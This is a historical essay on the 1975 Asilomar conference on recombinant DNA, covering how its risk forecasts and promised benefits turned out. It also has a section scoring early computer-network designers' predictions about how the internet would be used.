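Experience supported them, since the many mutant bacteria microbiologists had made were usually weak. The common laboratory strain, K-12, came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and normally fails to colonize the bowel. But it does survive passing through, which gives it a chance to transfer a plasmid to other bacteria.

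Davis's argument also assumed that the combinations laboratories were about to make had already occurred in nature. Grace notes that scientists did not yet know how often DNA moves between organisms. She compares the new bacteria to species that people carry to another continent, which can be unusually disruptive even though they did not evolve there. Resistance genes are another exception to Davis's argument, because they help bacteria compete wherever people use antibiotics. His argument therefore worked much better against fears about the cancer bacterium than against fears about the resistant one.

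In the months before the 1975 conference, scientists wrote to one another about stranger possibilities, which Krimsky sorted into eight groups. Ananda Chakrabarty, of General Electric, was interested in giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose. Roy Curtiss, of the University of Alabama, worried that such bacteria would destroy the roughage in people's diets and cause more bowel disease, including cancer. Chakrabarty replied that the bacteria would let hungry people get calories from plants they could not otherwise digest.

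Allan Campbell, of Stanford, considered what might happen if nitrogen-fixing genes reached organisms that lack them. He put the chance of a catastrophe at "extremely minute", but thought that a few thousand extra cancer deaths looked less important by comparison. Few others tried to weigh the size of a disaster against its probability.

### The Asilomar statement and the federal guidelines

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants at the February 1975 conference, 21 of them journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing the research or planning to, along with experts on the hazards. Neither Pollack nor Bernard Davis appears in Fredrickson's list of participants. Philippe Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

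*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four grades of risk and gave each a matching level of containment. For minimal risk, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. For high risk, they needed air locks, showers on the way out and a bacterial host that tests had shown could not grow outside the laboratory. Combining DNA from species that already exchanged genes in nature was usually a minimal risk. DNA from warm-blooded animals was at least a moderate risk, because it might contain viruses able to infect people.

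The organisers wanted to postpone three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. They wrote that the risks were hard to estimate accurately because of "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest themselves". They also said that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild and would need help from people who did.

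The biologists predicted that specially weakened bacteria and plasmids would become available "in the near future" and could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", and that estimates of risk would improve. They also wrote that many of the hazards "may" prove less serious or less probable than they suspected, but that claim would be hard to prove false.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted a draft of the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. On 23 June 1976 it replaced them with guidelines that it described as stricter, and it called the hazards still "difficult to evaluate" (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists six classes of forbidden experiment. Two were new: making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species, and deliberately releasing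 any organism with recombinant DNA. Because the hazards were conjectural, the NIH set containment high at first and planned to relax it as evidence came in.

The guidelines gave one precise number, a limit on escape. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use a weakened strain from which no more than one in 100 million copies of a test gene would survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had a comparable figure for what an escaped gene would do.

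### Too strict or too lax

The organisers badly misjudged how their colleagues would vote. One of them, quoted by Grace, later recalled avoiding a vote "because we thought we would be voted down". On the last morning Sydney Brenner, another organiser, forced a show of hands anyway, and the statement passed overwhelmingly. Stanley Cohen remembered only James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voting against it with him, but Waclaw Szybalski and Kourilsky later said they had also voted no.

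Cohen objected partly to the procedure. He refused to endorse a text whose final wording he had not seen, and he later complained of an "almost religious fervor" that made dissenters afraid to speak. He took the hazards seriously, and had helped write the plasmid working group's report, one of the most cautious documents at the conference. Lederberg feared that its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Both men were arguing about who would control research, and they could do so without disagreeing much about the danger.

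Watson's position is harder to follow. At the meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a speaker from Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be justified if they led to control of cancer, and Watson said he couldn't accept that so easily. He signed the 1974 letter, but seven months later he wanted the moratorium to end without categorical restrictions, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he complained that nobody could even measure the risks. That was true, but Berg's committee had asked for the moratorium for much the same reason.

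Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted stricter rules than the rest of his panel, which proposed letting work with animal viruses resume under existing safety rules for tumour viruses. He alone refused to sign, and wrote a one-page minority report saying that researchers should first develop safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the whole panel endorsed weakened hosts in addition to physical barriers, and the final statement required them for most such experiments.

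Other critics thought the conference was the wrong body to decide. In an open letter, the activist group Science for the People said molecular biologists could not regulate the work "wisely" by themselves and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The signers included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

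Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, argued that a natural barrier separates bacteria from higher organisms and that the new methods would break it. Davis had claimed nearly the opposite, that such combinations occur in nature all the time. Their disagreement was factual, so experiments could settle it.

Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical work had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, raised an objection that was harder to answer with experiments. In a letter to *Science* in June 1976, he attacked the choice of a human gut bacterium as the host and argued that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. Berg accepted the point about irreversibility, and told Grace in 2015 that it had been a reason for special concern. Irreversibility justifies caution even when the probability of harm is low, but it does not determine how much caution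 is enough, because the same objection applies to an organism with a one in a billion chance of doing harm.

The argument reached the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci suggested to the press that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held a hearing that ran until one in the morning, and two weeks later it voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents. The board was made up mostly of non-scientists, with no research of their own to protect, and included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. It visited laboratories and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. It came to roughly the same conclusion as the experts, and on its advice the city passed a law that largely copied the NIH guidelines.

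### Weapons, human genetic engineering and industry

When David Baltimore opened the 1975 conference, he said that it would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of the new methods in weapons. Human genetic engineering, he said, was so full of values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. The organisers knew that people were already thinking about this subject. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, quotes a prediction in a medical magazine of May 1973 that it would be "widely discussed by layman and scientists alike". Mertz had worried from the start that her experiment might be a step towards eugenics.

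The organisers gave some of their other reasons much later. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that there had been too little time, and that such applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". Berg told Grace that the participants had felt they had no control over germ warfare. Baltimore gave a reason at the time, writing in a 1975 letter that the conference had left out biological warfare because it was more concerned with what current research might do to public health.

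The plasmid working group, Cohen, Novick and colleagues, raised the subject of weapons anyway. In *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms*, they wrote that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" lay in military applications, and called for an international treaty to forbid them. They had studied laboratory accidents more thoroughly than anyone else, and they thought weapons might be a greater danger. The conference's published statement omits their warning.

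Baltimore did not exclude commercial use, but the participants gave it little attention. Krimsky complained that they had mainly assessed experiments they wanted to do themselves and had taken "no cognizance of commercial ventures" or of other uses and misuses outside universities. The complaint is largely fair, though the organisers did warn in one sentence that "serious problems may arise" in the longer term from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The working group on animal and plant DNA imagined drug factories growing huge numbers of insulin-producing bacteria, and recommended that nobody do this until tests had shown that the bacteria would be harmless if they escaped.

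Berg later recalled that the drug company Eli Lilly had sent someone because it was the main producer of insulin. Fredrickson's list of participants includes people from Merck, General Electric and Searle, but nobody from Lilly.

Grace looked for any sign that the conference had prepared for dangers more than fifteen years away, and found none. Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years off, because they were busy with what was already possible. The documents of the time fit his recollection, since they deal almost entirely with experiments that somebody could have started that month. Looking less than five years ahead was too short to cover industrial uses, since human trials of insulin made by engineered bacteria began in 1980, five years after the conference.

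The focus on the near term was partly deliberate. In 1978 Singer called predicting the dates of scientific advances "a foolish exercise doomed to failure and therefore a waste of time". The organisers also expected the risks to look smaller as knowledge grew, so they saw little need to plan far ahead. That was sensible for accidents, because researchers can test whether an escaped bacterium survives, but it was a weaker reason for leaving out weapons, because anyone who wanted to make them would learn from the same research.

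### The promised benefits

The organisers asked for the benefits to be played down at the conference, and Baltimore told the participants that the hazards mattered more. In their published statement, the organisers promised that the methods would "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", but said only that there was every reason to expect some practical uses. In conversation, the participants talked more freely about insulin from bacteria, gene therapy for untreatable diseases, and crops that would fix their own nitrogen and need no fertiliser. Berg remembered growth hormone as another hope.

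By 1976 the promises had become more public. When the NIH announced its guidelines, it cited the prospect of making drugs in microorganisms and of preventing or modifying some hereditary defects. In April the Federation of American Scientists, which physicists had founded thirty years earlier to deal with the consequences of splitting the atom, told its members that genetic engineering might ultimately offer "the risky potential of improving man himself", though only after long periods of work (FAS 1976).

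Some biologists thought the promised benefits were overstated. Ken Murray, who worked on phages in Edinburgh, warned in 1974 against overselling the social benefits, and Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called them "pie-in-the-sky" on American television in 1977. Like the warnings, the promises had no dates attached. But several were for a specific product, such as human insulin, so anyone could later check whether it had reached patients.

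## Laboratory tests of the feared hazards and fifty years of genetic engineering

Researchers could separately test most of the steps by which an engineered bacterium might harm the public, and they published the first results within months of the Asilomar conference. The results favoured the biologists who had thought the danger was small. The subjects that the conference had left off its agenda proved more troublesome.

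### Swallowing the laboratory strain

In 1975 two British bacteriologists, H. Williams Smith and E. S. Anderson, each reported in *Nature* on volunteers who had drunk live K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The doses contained billions of bacteria, far more than a careless worker would be likely to swallow. K-12 disappeared from the volunteers' stools within about a week, while some ordinary gut strains stay for months. It also rarely passed plasmids to the bacteria already living in the gut. But the volunteers were few and healthy, and K-12 might have survived longer in a patient taking an antibiotic it could resist.

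In June 1977 several dozen specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Some of them had deliberately tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes that help other bacteria cause disease, but it had stayed harmless. An epidemic strain has to get past stomach acid, attach itself to the gut, withstand the immune system and survive the journey to the next person. These abilities depend on many genes working together, so a stray piece of animal DNA was very unlikely to supply them.

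The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that the participants agreed unanimously that such work could not convert K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Two of them, Bruce Levin and Richard Goldstein, wrote that his summary was too reassuring, since the meeting had not settled whether K-12 might pass new genes to hardier wild strains. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) described the consensus as that K-12 is harmless and that inserted DNA can't make it a pathogen at all. This goes further than Gorbach's summary, because a bacterium can make one laboratory worker ill without starting an epidemic. Later experiments showed that K-12 can gain some harmful abilities if researchers deliberately give it enough genes from a disease-causing relative.

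Biologists had meanwhile bred the weakened strains that the Asilomar statement had promised. According to Talbot, these strains needed nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and sunlight and bile acids harmed them. Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama made the best-known one, which the NIH approved in 1976. It was hardier than people had believed. In 1980 Stuart Levy and colleagues at Tufts University reported that it could pass through the human gut alive, and that carrying a common laboratory plasmid helped it survive. It did not colonize the gut, so the finding revealed no new danger to the public, but the NIH had required this strain for some of the riskier experiments because it was supposed to die outside the laboratory.

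### Polyoma virus in mice

None of this tested the fear that had started the debate, that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might give people cancer. The NIH planned a "worst case" experiment to test this. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described the laboratory for it, a white trailer behind barbed wire in Bethesda, with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that workers reached into through gloves.

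Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. It suited the experiment because mice catch it easily, their blood shows antibodies after even a mild infection, and it is not known to harm people. The researchers joined the virus's whole DNA to plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*, and fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. They reported in *Science* in March 1979 that no mouse caught polyoma from eating the bacteria, or from an injection of bacteria whose plasmids carried a single copy of the viral DNA.

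A negative result like this could simply mean that the dose was too small. To check, the group measured how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that an injection of between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Polyoma DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so a microgram holds roughly 1.7 × 10¹¹ copies, and the infectious dose was between 17 million and 170 million copies. A billion bacteria with one copy each would carry

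10⁹ / (1.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 6 times

the larger of these doses, and about 60 times the smaller. So there was plenty of viral DNA in a large injection of bacteria, but it did not get out of them in a form that could start an infection. Israel and colleagues also fed mice whole micrograms of the pure DNA, at least a thousand times the dose that worked by injection, and the mice stayed healthy.

The researchers also put polyoma DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, and this produced one positive result. Injecting purified lambda particles infected mice when the particles carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end.

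Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that December that the experiments had not assessed all the risks and that supporters of the work gave too little weight to its positive result. Cloning had given polyoma a new, though inefficient, route into an animal. Other critics complained that the experiments used only one virus, one animal species and a weak bacterial host, and did not test what would happen if a vigorous wild strain picked up the genes. The experiments also did not cover different kinds of hazard, such as a gut bacterium that made a hormone.

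Supporters replied that laboratory workers do not inject themselves with purified lambda particles, and that even these were far less infectious than ordinary polyoma virus. They concluded that anyone worried about polyoma should prefer to have it inside *E. coli*. James Watson had used a similar comparison against the Asilomar rules. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976), which he directed, argued in its annual report that there was no effective way to regulate work with known pathogens, so logical rules for dangers that were even harder to measure seemed unattainable.

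The reply is convincing about polyoma, since it compares the engineered organism with the natural one that researchers were already handling. It does less to answer the complaint about scope. Also, small groups of animals can't reveal small risks. Suppose that 30 mice eat the bacteria and that each has a 10% chance of infection. All 30 will escape with a probability of

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

so 30 healthy mice are decent evidence against a risk of 10% and almost none against a risk of 0.1%. Experimenters make up for this with enormous doses, which works if the risk rises with the number of bacteria. The cancer fear was also right about one step in the chain. Other researchers later gave newborn rodents tumours by injecting less than a microgram of purified polyoma DNA. The DNA is dangerous if it reaches the right cells, and the bacteria turned out to be a very poor way of getting it there.

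### Lifting the rules

The NIH began to relax its guidelines before the polyoma results were published. The first full revision took effect on 22 December 1978. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. Talbot gives the Falmouth consensus and later meetings on viruses and plant diseases as part of the background to this change. The NIH did not settle its formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979.

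*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how the NIH later relaxed its rules. The NIH lowered the requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and made further reductions in November. In July 1981 it fully exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies.

Some of the people who had asked for the rules now wanted to stop enforcing them. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep simpler rules that still bound institutions with NIH money. A December 1981 draft had dropped every prohibition but kept warnings against cloning toxin genes and against giving microbes drug resistance that they lacked. Berg's committee had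 raised both concerns in 1974, and these concerns outlasted the fear about animal DNA.

The caution had drawbacks. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them. In the foreword to the same book, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He attributes much of the delay to the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for changing them.

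How much harm a two-year delay did depends on what the research would have produced. Doctors used to treat very short children with growth hormone from the pituitary glands of corpses, and some batches carried a fatal brain disease. More than 100 people in France died after treatment in the mid-1980s. American regulators approved the engineered hormone, which can't carry the disease, in October 1985. Nobody has shown that the guidelines delayed it, and French patients might not have received it immediately even if it had been approved earlier. But if the guidelines did delay it by two years, some of those deaths should be counted among their harms.

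### Were the people who saw no risk right?

Looking back after twenty years, Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that some scientists had thought the research was flirting with disaster, while others had argued that the new cells and viruses "posed no risk at all". They wrote that the overwhelming assessment by 1995 was that the second group had been correct. Researchers had done millions of experiments without incident, and applying the technology had caused no documented hazard to public health. Researchers had also found that species exchange DNA in nature. That finding settles the factual dispute between Bernard Davis and Robert Sinsheimer in Davis's favour.

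It is a generous verdict from two people who had organised the conference, and the size of the record supports most of it. A single harmless outcome hardly distinguishes a small risk from a tiny one, but a million outcomes can. If each experiment had a three in a million chance of causing a noticeable accident, the chance of a million in a row without one would be

(1 − 3/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

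The real risk per experiment was therefore probably lower, at least for the kinds of experiments people did. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a 1977 essay in The Harvard Crimson, correctly predicted that accumulated experience would eventually be the most reliable guide to the hazards.

The record has gaps, however. The millions of experiments were mostly alike, so they are far from a million independent tests. Few were of the types that the NIH forbade or kept under strict containment. People would notice an epidemic but might miss a slight rise in a common cancer thirty years later.

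The technology has harmed people in other ways, so "no risk at all" is also too strong. In 1989 about 1,500 Americans fell ill, and at least 37 died, after taking a food supplement that a Japanese company made with engineered bacteria. The company had recently changed both the bacteria and its filtering, and investigators never established which change was to blame. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a fairly healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors in Paris and London then used engineered viruses to treat 20 boys born without working immune systems. The treatment helped most of them, but five developed leukaemia after the virus inserted itself near genes that control cell growth, and one died. Robert Pollack had worried in 1971 that an engineered virus might cause cancer, and these viruses eventually did, though in patients who were deliberately treated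 with them.

Antibiotic resistance also spread, but recombinant DNA had little to do with it. The signatories of the 1974 letter feared that a laboratory might create a resistant strain by accident, but doctors and farmers were already producing such strains every day by using antibiotics. Testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) described meningitis bacteria that resisted ampicillin, and typhoid bacteria in Vietnam and Mexico that had become resistant through indiscriminate use of another antibiotic.

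Walters accepts most of this history but denies that Berg and Singer were wrong to raise the alarm. He points out that in 1973 or 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the harm, although they knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers. Given that evidence, it was prudent to think carefully before starting, whatever happened later. He contrasts this caution with officials' reassurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic and about beef during the mad cow disease outbreak.

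His argument is sound for the 1974 moratorium, which was short and did little harm. It is weaker for the rules of 1977 and 1978, because by then the volunteer studies and the Falmouth meeting had removed much of the uncertainty. It is also no evidence that the warning was accurate. The biologists of 1974 identified a possible harm and took a reasonable precaution, but the colleagues who told them that K-12 would not spread made the better forecast.

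### Patents, crops, weapons and embryos

The conference's narrow agenda held up much worse than its safety rules. There was already commercial interest in the technology when it met. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) notes that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the 1974 letter, applied for a patent on their method of joining DNA later that year. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in favor of Ananda Chakrabarty that people could patent living things made by genetic engineering. Chakrabarty had argued about bacteria that digest cellulose in the period before the Asilomar conference. Stanford and the University of California earned about $250 million from the Cohen-Boyer patent before it expired in 1997.

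Money changed the research itself. Walters cites NIH figures showing that American companies spent $6.2 billion on health research in 1986, slightly less than the federal government's $6.8 billion. In 1995 they spent $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. Berg and Singer worried that the new ties between universities and companies would make it harder to keep science open. The 1975 statement had one sentence about large-scale industrial use and nothing about who would own the results, which was a serious omission.

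Participants at Asilomar only partly foresaw the dispute over engineered crops. They raised the risk of ecological disruption, and one such problem occurred when weeds near these crops evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers spray on them. They did not foresee a public argument about food, labels and corporate power that would keep the crops out of most European fields. Berg and Singer complained that regulators were stricter with precisely engineered plants than with conventionally bred ones, whose genetic changes nobody had examined. They also noted that leading American chefs accepted the bred varieties but opposed the engineered ones.

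Some of the argument returned to a fear that some people had in the 1970s, that DNA from food could enter gut bacteria. Grist reported a British experiment in which seven volunteers, whose lower bowels had been surgically removed, ate a burger and a milkshake containing engineered soya. Gut bacteria from three of them carried traces of the crop's herbicide-resistance gene. This suggests that such transfer can occasionally happen, but it is not evidence of harm.

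Weapons were the gravest subject the organisers excluded. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme in the early 1970s to apply molecular biology to germ warfare. It employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make disease agents harder to treat. The Soviet Union was a party to the international convention banning biological weapons, which came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

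In 1975 the conference's plasmid working group wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger, a better warning than any in the published statement. The group's remedy was a treaty, but one already existed and did not work. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to the guidelines and decided against it because, Johnson reports, the 1972 convention was broad enough to cover recombinant DNA. By then the Soviet programme had been violating the convention for seven years. Nothing biologists said in California was likely to stop a programme that Soviet leaders had already approved, so leaving weapons out of the statement was a failure of foresight with probably small consequences.

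Two younger scientists, Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro, had raised these subjects years earlier. When they announced in 1969 that they had isolated a gene, they told reporters that in their work "the bad far outweighs the good". According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), they mentioned eugenics and designer babies, and the historian Matthew Cobb adds that they foresaw biological weapons. Their overall judgement now looks too gloomy, but they chose better subjects to worry about than the conference did.

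The organisers believed that human genetic engineering was still a distant prospect, and they were half right. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA, and the NIH punished him. Changes that children would inherit took much longer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A discussion in 1975 would have been 43 years early, though people could already have made the same objections then.

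### The promised benefits

| Promise or forecast of the 1970s | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA will revolutionise molecular biology | Nearly every laboratory in the field uses it | Borne out |
| Weakened hosts will be available "in the near future" | The NIH approved one in 1976 | Borne out |
| Weakened hosts can make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude" | They survived less well than ordinary strains, but better than expected | Partly borne out |
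| Bacteria will make human insulin | American approval in 1982 | Borne out |
| Bacteria will make human growth hormone | American approval in 1985 | Borne out |
| Important products will arrive soon | A few in the early 1980s, many only later | Partly borne out |
| Gene therapy will treat untreatable diseases | Lasting successes from about 2000 | Borne out |
| Crops will fix their own nitrogen | No farmer grows one | Not borne out |

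The promises about medicine held up best. Drug companies now make insulin in engineered organisms on an industrial scale, and the first product reached patients seven years after Asilomar. But Berg and Singer recalled that useful products took longer than the optimists of 1975 had predicted, because manipulating genes was harder than it looked. This delay is part of why the promises with no date score better in the table. Gene therapy would have missed almost any deadline that an enthusiast might have set in 1975.

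Making insulin in bacteria took one human gene, and researchers could check within days whether a bacterium was producing it. Fixing nitrogen takes many genes acting together, and the oxygen that leaves produce destroys the key enzyme. In 1983 Talbot still listed nitrogen-fixing crops as a future goal that would eliminate the need for fertiliser. The engineered crops that farmers took up from the mid-1990s mostly resist insects or tolerate weedkillers. Each trait usually needs only one or two genes, and hardly anyone had promised either at Asilomar.

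Scientists also failed to foresee some of the largest benefits, including discoveries about how life works. Berg and Singer cite the discovery that animal genes contain long interruptions that the cell edits out. They admit that "very few" of those at Asilomar had foreseen how widely the technology would spread or how fast biologists' understanding would deepen.

### Biologists look back in 2025

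In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, roughly twice as many as in 1975. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the first conference in three incompatible ways, which Cernea Clark describes. Some see it as a model of responsible self-government, others think it disrupted research needlessly, and others think an elite used it to escape outside regulation. The K-12 evidence gives some support to the complaint about disruption, and the patent application fits poorly with the idea of disinterested self-government.

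Several biologists defended the original approach for its time. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said that gathering the experts had been appropriate when so few people could do the work. He now thinks that the stakes are much higher and that researchers should not be the only ones to decide. In 2022, Cobb and Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, credited it with producing measures that let people use the technology safely.

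The anniversary programme mostly covered topics that the first conference had left out. These included biological weapons, which the participants in 1975 had excluded, and the deliberate release of engineered organisms. John Marken, of the California Institute of Technology, described bacteria that might live in concrete and repair its cracks. He pointed out that this contradicts the assumption of fifty years ago that recombinant organisms would stay inside a laboratory. The 1975 rules relied on containment, which does not help with organisms meant to survive outdoors.

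The K-12 tests also offer little reassurance about research that makes dangerous pathogens more harmful or more transmissible in order to study them. K-12 was safe because it lacked nearly everything an epidemic strain needs, but these experiments start with organisms that already cause disease. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The US government issued a new policy on such work in May 2024, and a year later President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The Asilomar statement had deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and work on such microbes has remained contentious.

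At the meeting, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota warned of a newer hazard, "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such organisms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Adamala belongs to a group of scientists who asked their colleagues in December 2024 not to create them. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the group thought it was probably at least ten years away.

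## What network designers expected the internet to be used for

The engineers who designed the first computer networks wrote mostly about benefits, unlike the biologists of the 1970s, who wrote mostly about hazards. They seldom gave dates. Many of their forecasts about how people would use a network were good, but they thought much less about who would pay for it and who would control it.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
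|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | AT&T | Packet switching will not work | The internet runs on it | Not borne out |
| 1964 | Paul Baran | A network with many routes can survive a nuclear attack | Nobody has tested one | Cannot be scored |
| 1965 | Donald Davies | Five commercial uses, from shop payments to betting | All five are routine | Borne out |
| 1965 | Davies | Shopping will be a large part of the traffic | A large part of retail spending, but little of the data | Partly borne out |
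| 1966 | Davies | Business will generate more traffic than science | It does | Borne out |
| 1966 | Baran | People will shop by screen in 2000 | They could, though few did | Borne out |
| 1967 | Larry Roberts | Messages are not an important reason for a network | Email became the main use | Not borne out |
| 1968 | J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor | Machines will beat face-to-face communication "in a few years" | They did not | Not borne out |
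| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Online communities will form around common interests | Millions have | Borne out |
| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Shared interests will decide people's closest contacts more than proximity | For some people | Partly borne out |
| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | People will seldom travel purely for business | Business travel grew | Not borne out |
| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Networks will offer advice, news and reference works | They do | Borne out |
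| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Life online will be happier | The evidence conflicts | Cannot be scored |
| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Unequal access may widen inequality | People without access lost opportunities | Borne out |
| 1968 | Licklider and Taylor | Unemployment will disappear | A joke, with conditions that nobody met | Cannot be scored |
| 1974 | Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn | Networks with different owners will need accounting | It came about twenty years later | Partly borne out |
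| 1976 | Louis Pouzin | Carriers and the computer industry will fight for control | They did | Borne out |
| 1976 | Pouzin | The fight will come down to IBM against the carriers | Neither side won | Not borne out |

### Shopping by screen

Baran worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and he wanted a command network that could survive a nuclear attack. Existing networks were mostly centralised, so an enemy could disable them by destroying a few points. Baran proposed a mesh of simple relay computers with many routes between any two places. In Communications of the ACM's *SIGCOMM's Archaeological Journey Into Networking's Past*, he explains that redundant paths can make a network more reliable than its parts. If each of three routes has a 50% chance of surviving, for example, the chance that at least one survives is

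1 − 0.5³ = 0.875,

provided that the routes fail independently, which a large attack might not allow. The Air Force never built his network. Roberts, who managed the design of the ARPANET, denied that surviving an attack had anything to do with it.

Baran also forecast a civilian use, shopping from home. *Computer networks and the Internet* (Clark, Field and Richards, 2010), a history of attempts to predict the network's future, quotes his 2001 recollection of a talk he gave to marketing experts around December 1966. He remembered describing shopping through a television set, in a virtual department store where a customer who wanted a drill would click on hardware, then on tools, and finally call up a consumer group's ratings. Online shops worked much like this by 2000, although they accounted for under 1% of American retail sales that year. Baran had seen such shops by 2001, which may have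 influenced his memory, and he may not have said "click" in 1966, when hardly anyone had used a computer mouse. RAND printed a version of the talk in 1968, so at least its subject is not in doubt.

Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, began by considering commercial uses. The government had put him in charge of its support for the British computer industry, which it feared American companies would displace. By 1965 he was listing remote data processing, point-of-sale payments, database queries, remote control of machines and online betting as possible uses. In a draft of 10 November that year, quoted in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the greatest traffic could come only if the public used the network for "everyday purposes such as shopping". He also thought businesses might make fewer phone calls, and named unauthorised access to data as a problem for research.

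Campbell-Kelly (1988), in *Data Communications at the National Physical Laboratory (1965-1975)*, explains why Davies looked beyond scientific uses. A person typing to a distant computer used only a few per cent of a telephone line's capacity. This waste hardly mattered to American academics, who worked on campus or dialled in with cheap local calls. But businesses had to connect branches in different cities, and only the largest could afford private networks.

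*Proposal for a Digital Communication Network* (Davies, 1966) broke a commercial purchase into seven steps, from the first enquiry about price to the clearing of the payment. The supplier, the buyer, the transport firms and the banks would each keep their own files, so one human action might set off several exchanges between computers. Online orders work this way today. Davies also predicted that the digital network would absorb Telex, the public teleprinter service, and that a single network might carry speech as well in the "distant future". BT closed its telex service in 2008, and in 2024 announced that it would shut down Britain's old telephone network by the end of January 2027.

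His forecast about shopping depends on how one measures traffic. More than a quarter of British retail spending is now online, but an order takes very little data, and most of what the internet carries is video. Davies expected to charge about a penny per packet, and his colleagues were soon studying packets of 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. An hour of high-definition video takes roughly 3 gigabytes, which is

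3,000,000,000 / 128 ≈ 23 million packets.

The hour would have cost about £98,000, at 240 old pennies to the pound. Davies also noted that the cost of computing was halving every three years. If his price had fallen at that rate until 2026, it would have halved twenty times, and the same hour would now cost about 9p. But he expected computer technology to stabilise after one more large fall in costs.

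### Licklider and Taylor's article

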